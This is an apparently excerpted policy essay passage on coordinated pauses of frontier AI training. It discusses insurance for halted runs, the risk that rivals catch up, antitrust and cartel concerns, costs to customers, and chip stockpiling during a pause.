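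Ordinary insurers would have trouble covering losses from a halted training run. One safety finding could halt every customer's run at once, and each customer knows more about its own models than the insurer does. Business-interruption policies also usually require physical damage. A policy that paid a fixed amount for each day of an ordered halt would avoid arguments about the size of the loss, but the insurer would still want proof of good safeguards.

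After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded a mutual insurer that helps pay for replacement power when an accident shuts down a member's reactor. AI developers could set up a similar insurer, but they have no long record of halts on which to base premiums, and two developers would probably account for much of the risk.

### The case against coordinated pauses

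A coordinated pause gives developers outside it time to catch up. The earlier comparison with China suggests that a two-week pause would matter little, but one of several months might matter a lot. Cooperation may also be hard to get. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that a Chinese state newspaper described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Domestic developers could also refuse to join unless the law required them to.

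Critics also fear that the leading companies would use safety to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules. These critics have an obvious interest in opposing the exemption, as the larger companies do in getting it, but they may still be right.

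A pause that binds only the largest developers should help smaller ones by giving them time to catch up. Permanent rules are more likely to protect large companies from competition, for example by requiring expensive tests that a new company can't afford. A halting law could limit this problem by exempting small developers and letting public officials choose the tests.

Delay also hurts the people who would have used the model. Customers can often buy from a rival when one developer stops, but not during a coordinated pause. If each developer would have earned $5 billion a year from its new model, and customers value the model at twice its price, a two-week delay costs customers about $190 million in lost benefits per developer. Delaying a medical advance could do far more harm than that, though a disaster caused by a model could also set medicine back.

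Chips can pile up while training is paused. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used for frontier training runs grows at least fourfold a year. If developers kept buying chips at that pace during a six-month pause, they could restart with a run twice as large as was possible before it. Progress might then jump, leaving less time to notice new dangers. A two-week pause would allow an increase of only about 5%.

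The size of this jump is uncertain. Developers might order fewer chips if they expected a long pause, and in 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. Participants could also agree to restart in stages. They might limit the first run to the size planned before the pause, and use the additional chips only after testing the result. That would reduce the jump, but it would prolong the delay and leave more of the new chips unused for training.
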